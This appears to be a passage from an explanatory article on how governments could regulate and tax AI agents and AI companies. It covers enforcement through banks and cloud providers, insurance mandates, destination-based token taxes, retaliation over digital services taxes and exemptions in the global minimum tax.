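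Governments could enforce rules on agents where they have to deal with regulated companies, such as banks, card networks, large shops and cloud providers. California could require any company whose agents sell to Californians to carry insurance, wherever the company was formed, much as states already require of drivers. Governments could also control payments in stablecoins, since a 2025 American law requires issuers to be able to freeze them. They couldn't reach agents that trade only with one another, on private machines and in a cryptocurrency without an issuer, until those agents needed something from outside.

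Taxes can also be based on where the customer lives. The EU already charges value-added tax on digital services this way, even if the seller is on another continent. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens the same way, so that moving a data centre would not change the tax owed, and countries without AI companies of their own would also receive some of the revenue.

But the companies' home governments can retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues conclude that groups of countries should act together, and point to the EU, which brought in its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

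Even large groups of countries sometimes weaken the rules they agree on. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that big multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax everywhere. If a subsidiary pays 5 per cent in one country, its parent's government can collect the other 10, so a low rate no longer attracts the company. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the main top-up taxes, and most of the largest AI companies are American.
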